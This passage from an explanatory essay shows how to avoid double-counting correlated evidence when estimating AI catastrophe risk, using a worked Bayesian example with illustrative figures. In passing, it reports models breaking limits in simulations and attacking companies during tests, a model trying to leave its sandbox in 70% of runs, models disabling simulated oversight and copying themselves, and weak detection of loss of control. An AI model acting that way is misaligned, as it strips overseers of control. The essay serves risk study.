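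Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only each source's first report. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their typical error rose from almost zero to 21 percentage points when the reports were independent. For Haiku, the instruction raised the error from 12 points to 21 when the reports were independent, but lowered it from 18 to 3 when they were fully dependent. A milder note, which said that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did.

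Real evidence about AI does not come with an exact correlation. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the figures, Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 before. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the models had less information.

An analyst can remove some of the dependence before a model weighs the evidence. Metales and colleagues gave models only one report from each group of copies their software detected. In a simulated stream of news, this reduced the share of copied false statements that the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, while their acceptance of true statements fell by at most 4.2 points on average. Software that compares wording cannot detect that two differently written studies share a premise or a faulty grader, so the analyst has to trace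 those links herself and tell the model about them.

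## A full assessment, worked through with numbers

Suppose an assessor wants to estimate the probability that, by 31 December 2030, an AI system acting outside the scope its operator authorised will cause a single event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The prior and likelihood ratios in her calculation illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk.

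The claim has a date and two thresholds, so people can later check it. It excludes an attack on a hospital by a criminal using an obedient AI system, but includes aّ company's AI agent breaking into a power grid to finish a task. The assessor also needs a rule for cases where the operator set no clear limits, since the models in the 2026 breaches had no stated limit on which systems they could target. She decides that a system exceeds its scope if it interferes with people or property that its operator had no right to interfere with.

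### Four lines of evidence

She starts from a prior of 10% and has four lines of evidence for the claim.

| Line | Finding | Premise it needs | Sources in common with other lines | Ratio alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | AI systems complete longer and longer tasks | Skill on test tasks carries over to real work | METR's tasks, which the surveyed experts also knew about | 1.5 |
| Incidents | Models attacked real companies during cybersecurity tests | Behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use | Some of the same models and the same developer as the experiments | 1.6 |
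| Experiments | Models broke limits in simulated tasks | Behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use | Some of the same models and the same developer as the incidents | 1.6 |
| Survey | Experts consider the claim fairly likely | Experts know something that the other lines leave out | Published trends, experiments and arguments | 2 |

The ratios are small because each one applies to the whole claim. A model could be very capable, and willing to ignore its instructions, without ever having access to anything that would let it do $100 billion of damage.

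The incidents and the experiments each have a ratio of 1.6 because the assessor uses the values from the earlier shared-premise example, including a 50% chance that the premise is true.

### From 46% to 27%

Multiplying the four ratios gives 7.68, which raises the probability from 10% to 46%. The corrected calculation combines the incidents and experiments using the formula for a shared premise, which gives a joint ratio of 1.88 instead of 2.56. It also gives the survey a ratio of only 1.2, because the assessor thinks the experts based most of their view on evidence she has already counted.

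| After adding | Ratio if independent | Probability | Corrected ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 10% | | 10% |
| Trend | 1.5 | 14% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Incidents | 1.6 | 21% | 1.6 | 21% |
| Experiments | 1.6 | 30% | 1.18 | 24% |
| Survey | 2 | 46% | 1.2 | 27% |

The corrected product is 3.39. The experiments now multiply the odds by only 1.18 because the assessor entered the incidents first. If the assessor had entered the experiments first, the incidents would have had the smaller ratio, and the product would still have been 3.39.

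The survey accounts for more of the difference than the shared premise does. Correcting only the survey would lower the result from 46% to 34%, and correcting only the incidents and experiments would lower it to 39%.

### What the result depends on most

To see how much each part matters, the assessor changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the corrected calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | 27% |
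| Leave out the trend | 20% |
| Leave out the incidents, or the experiments | 24% |
| Leave out the survey | 24% |
| Count the survey at its full ratio of 2 | 39% |
| Assume that the trend also needs the shared premise | 21% |
| Give the shared premise a 20% chance | 20% |
| Give the shared premise a 90% chance | 56% |
| Start from a prior of 5% | 15% |
| Start from a prior of 20% | 46% |

Leaving out any one line of evidence lowers the result by at most seven points. The calculated drop for the trend is slightly too large, because without the trend, the survey would be her only source for some of the information they share, and she should give it a higher ratio.

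The shared premise affects the result more than any single line of evidence does. Raising its probability from 20% to 90% raises the result by 36 points. The result would be 17% if the assessor knew the premise was false and 76% if she knew it was true. At 90%, the corrected result is higher than the original, uncorrected 46%, so the original figure is not an upper limit on what the evidence could support. The corrected result is higher because a more probable premise also makes the incidents and the experiments each stronger evidence. Multiplying their ratios as though they were independent would give 76% when the premise is at 90%.

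The prior matters almost as much. Someone who starts from 20% and corrects for dependence gets the same 46% as someone who starts from 10% and double-counts, so readers who see only the final figure cannot tell the two assessments apart.

Published research gives limited help in judging the premise. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. No study scored highly on external validity, which is how far a finding applies outside the experiment. This is a good reason not to give the premise a probability of 90%, but it does not show that the premise is false. Uuk and colleagues think this weakness in the evidence could also lead people to underestimate the risk.

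Comparing tests with routine work would help more. In Anthropic's simulations, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Companies that use both models could check how often each one exceeds its permissions on real tasks that it cannot finish within them. Behaviour in tests would probably be a good guide to behaviour in use if Sonnet 4.6 did so much more often, and a poor one if the two models behaved alike.

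Suppose this study has a 90% chance of finding such a difference if the premise is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Finding the difference would raise the result from 27% to 56%, and not finding it would lower the result to 18%.

### Adding contrary evidence

All four lines favour the claim, so the assessor also looks for evidence against it. Suppose a large company uses AI agents for routine work for a year and finds no out-of-scope action that cost anyone more than $1 million. She judges that this record has a 60% probability if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. The ratio of 0.67 lowers the result from 27% to 20%.

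This evidence has a premise of its own, that the company would have noticed a serious violation. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. If there is a 50% chance that the company's monitoring would miss every such violation, a clean record is certain in that case, whether or not the claim is true. The ratio becomes

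(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.84

and the result is 24%.

If a second company using the same monitoring software also reported a clean record, the result would fall only to 22%. Someone who trusted the software and treated the two records as independent would get 14%.

### Comparing the result with published forecasts

In its May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an event with the same thresholds but any AI-driven cause. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, although the product of two medians is only a rough guide to what a typical expert believes.

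The assessor's claim covers only some of these events. The forecasters most often expected them to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and many such events would not involve a system exceeding its scope. Anyone who assigns the narrower claim a probability of 24% must therefore assign the broader one at least 24%, well above the panel's 16%.

An assessor who reached this result with real figures would have to explain the gap. She might have known about the breaches that companies disclosed from July onwards, after the survey had closed, or her prior or ratios might have been too high. If she had taken her prior from the panel, she could not also count the panel's view as a line of evidence. It would be safer to base the prior on something that none of her four lines includes, such as how often other new technologies have caused disasters of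 this size.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a second group of experts gave 18 of 24 risks each more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further measures against them. Without knowing how the risks are related, a reader can conclude only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is above 10%. The chance would be more than 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but a single event could count under several of them, and a few common conditions could make many of them more likely together.

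The two surveys also define harm differently. MIT counted intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, and its threshold was one million deaths, compared with 50 in the other survey. The format may also matter because, according to MIT FutureTech, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm and the results are averages, which a few very worried people can raise. MIT Sloan reports that only five risks stayed above 10% when the experts assumed that organisations and governments would take reasonable, cost-effective precautions.

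### How the International AI Safety Report presents its evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on a similar mixture of evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it covers research published before December 2025. According to the report, the evidence is now robust for harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, but the evidence for risks from future systems comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

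They give no overall probability of losing control of AI, and say that some experts find it implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. They divide the question into three factors that would all have to be present: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. Evidence of growing capability then supports one of the three factors, which avoids the common mistake of treating it as direct evidence of catastrophe.

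Bengio and colleagues are also open about the premise that matters most in the worked example. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They add that current systems do not consistently show the relevant capabilities in deployment. However, they do not estimate how much weight the laboratory findings would lose if tests were a poor guide.

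Readers also have to notice when one source appears in several places. METR's 2025 paper on time horizons supports statements in four sections, on current capabilities, progress to 2030, reliability and loss of control. In the section on loss of control, the examples of models disabling simulated oversight and of a model copying itself to new servers both come from one laboratory study. Reusing sources is reasonable in a reference work, where people may read only one section, but someone who tallied the report's findings would count both sources more than once.

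Bengio and colleagues report a "high degree of convergence" on their core findings: capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected, evidence for several risks has grown, and current safeguards are improving but insufficient. The contributors still disagree about how severe the risks may become. Because they worked on the same text and read the same research, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from 100 people working separately. The report also draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, so an assessor should not count the two as separate sources on the speed of AI progress.

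The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called for threat analysis, studies of misalignment in existing systems and more evidence from independent evaluators, because companies have an economic interest in what they find about their own products. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported more experimental evidence of deceptive abilities but still a lack of detailed threat modelling. Much of the new evidence therefore depended on the same premise about tests as the old, which limits how much it can add.

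In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. It describes three conditions for loss of control that closely match the factors in the earlier report. The match is unsurprising, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the panel. The attack is new evidence because it happened after the report came out, but the brief's framework is not a second, independent finding.

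Bengio says the three conditions came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The victim was real, but OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time, so predicting harm in ordinary use from the attack still requires the premise about tests. The panel separates what happened in the attack from what more capable agents might do. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

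Uuk and colleagues used ratings instead of probabilities. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would apply elsewhere, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. They described the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than the probability of loss of control. They did not combine the eight properties into one estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together.

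The three raters' judgments may also be dependent, because the raters could see criticisms that language models had written of the same studies. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that these criticisms were a partly shared input. If the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, their three ratings would carry only about as much information as 1.5 independent ratings.

The two reviews also differ on whether AI models can recognise their circumstances. Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues rated this kind of awareness as "weakly implausible" in models up to mid-2025, because the strongest study they found was evidence against it, though more generous scoring could reverse the rating. Evidence that models lack this ability could directly lower the estimate in the worked example, because a model that cannot recognise a test is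 less able to evade human control. It could also make alarming test results more credible, because such a model has less opportunity to behave differently in tests.

### A template for reporting the result

A short report of the worked example could look like this. The figures include one company's clean record, with a 50% chance that its monitoring would miss a violation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
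| Claim | By 31 December 2030, an AI system acting outside its authorised scope causes a single event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage |
| Prior | 10%, from a source that is not among the lines below |
| Lines for the claim | Trend, incidents, experiments, survey |
| Lines against it | One company's clean record in routine use |
| Shared premises and sources | The incidents and experiments need behaviour in tests to carry over to use, and perhaps the trend does too. The experts had already seen much of the other evidence |
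| Result without correction | 36% |
| Result with correction | 24% |
| Range | 17% to 52%, if the premise about tests has between a 20% and a 90% chance of being true |
| What would change it | A comparison of models in tests and in routine work, which would move the result to about 52% or 16% |

The uncorrected result treats the clean record as fully reliable and multiplies all five ratios. Reporting both results shows readers how much the correction matters, and those who disagree about the premise can find a figure closer to their own view.

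### Signs of double-counting

A reader can often spot double-counting in a finished assessment without repeating the calculation. These are some of the signs:

- The writer says how many studies, experts or incidents support the claim, but not how many research teams, data sets or causes they came from.
- Several citations lead back to the same document, or the same growth rate appears once as a doubling time and again as growth per year.
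- An expert survey has full weight next to the trends and arguments that the experts themselves give as their reasons.
- The prior comes from a source that appears again later as evidence.
- The writer calls the result robust because it hardly changes when any one source is left out. In the worked example, leaving out the experiments lowers the corrected result only from 27% to 24%, but if their shared premise is false, the incidents lose their weight too.
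- The writer looks for common causes behind the other side's evidence but not behind their own.
- The conclusion is too confident for the evidence. Going from 10% to 95% takes a joint ratio of 171, so four independent lines would need an average ratio of about 3.6 each. If the writer describes every line as weak or merely suggestive, some of the confidence probably comes from counting the same information twice.
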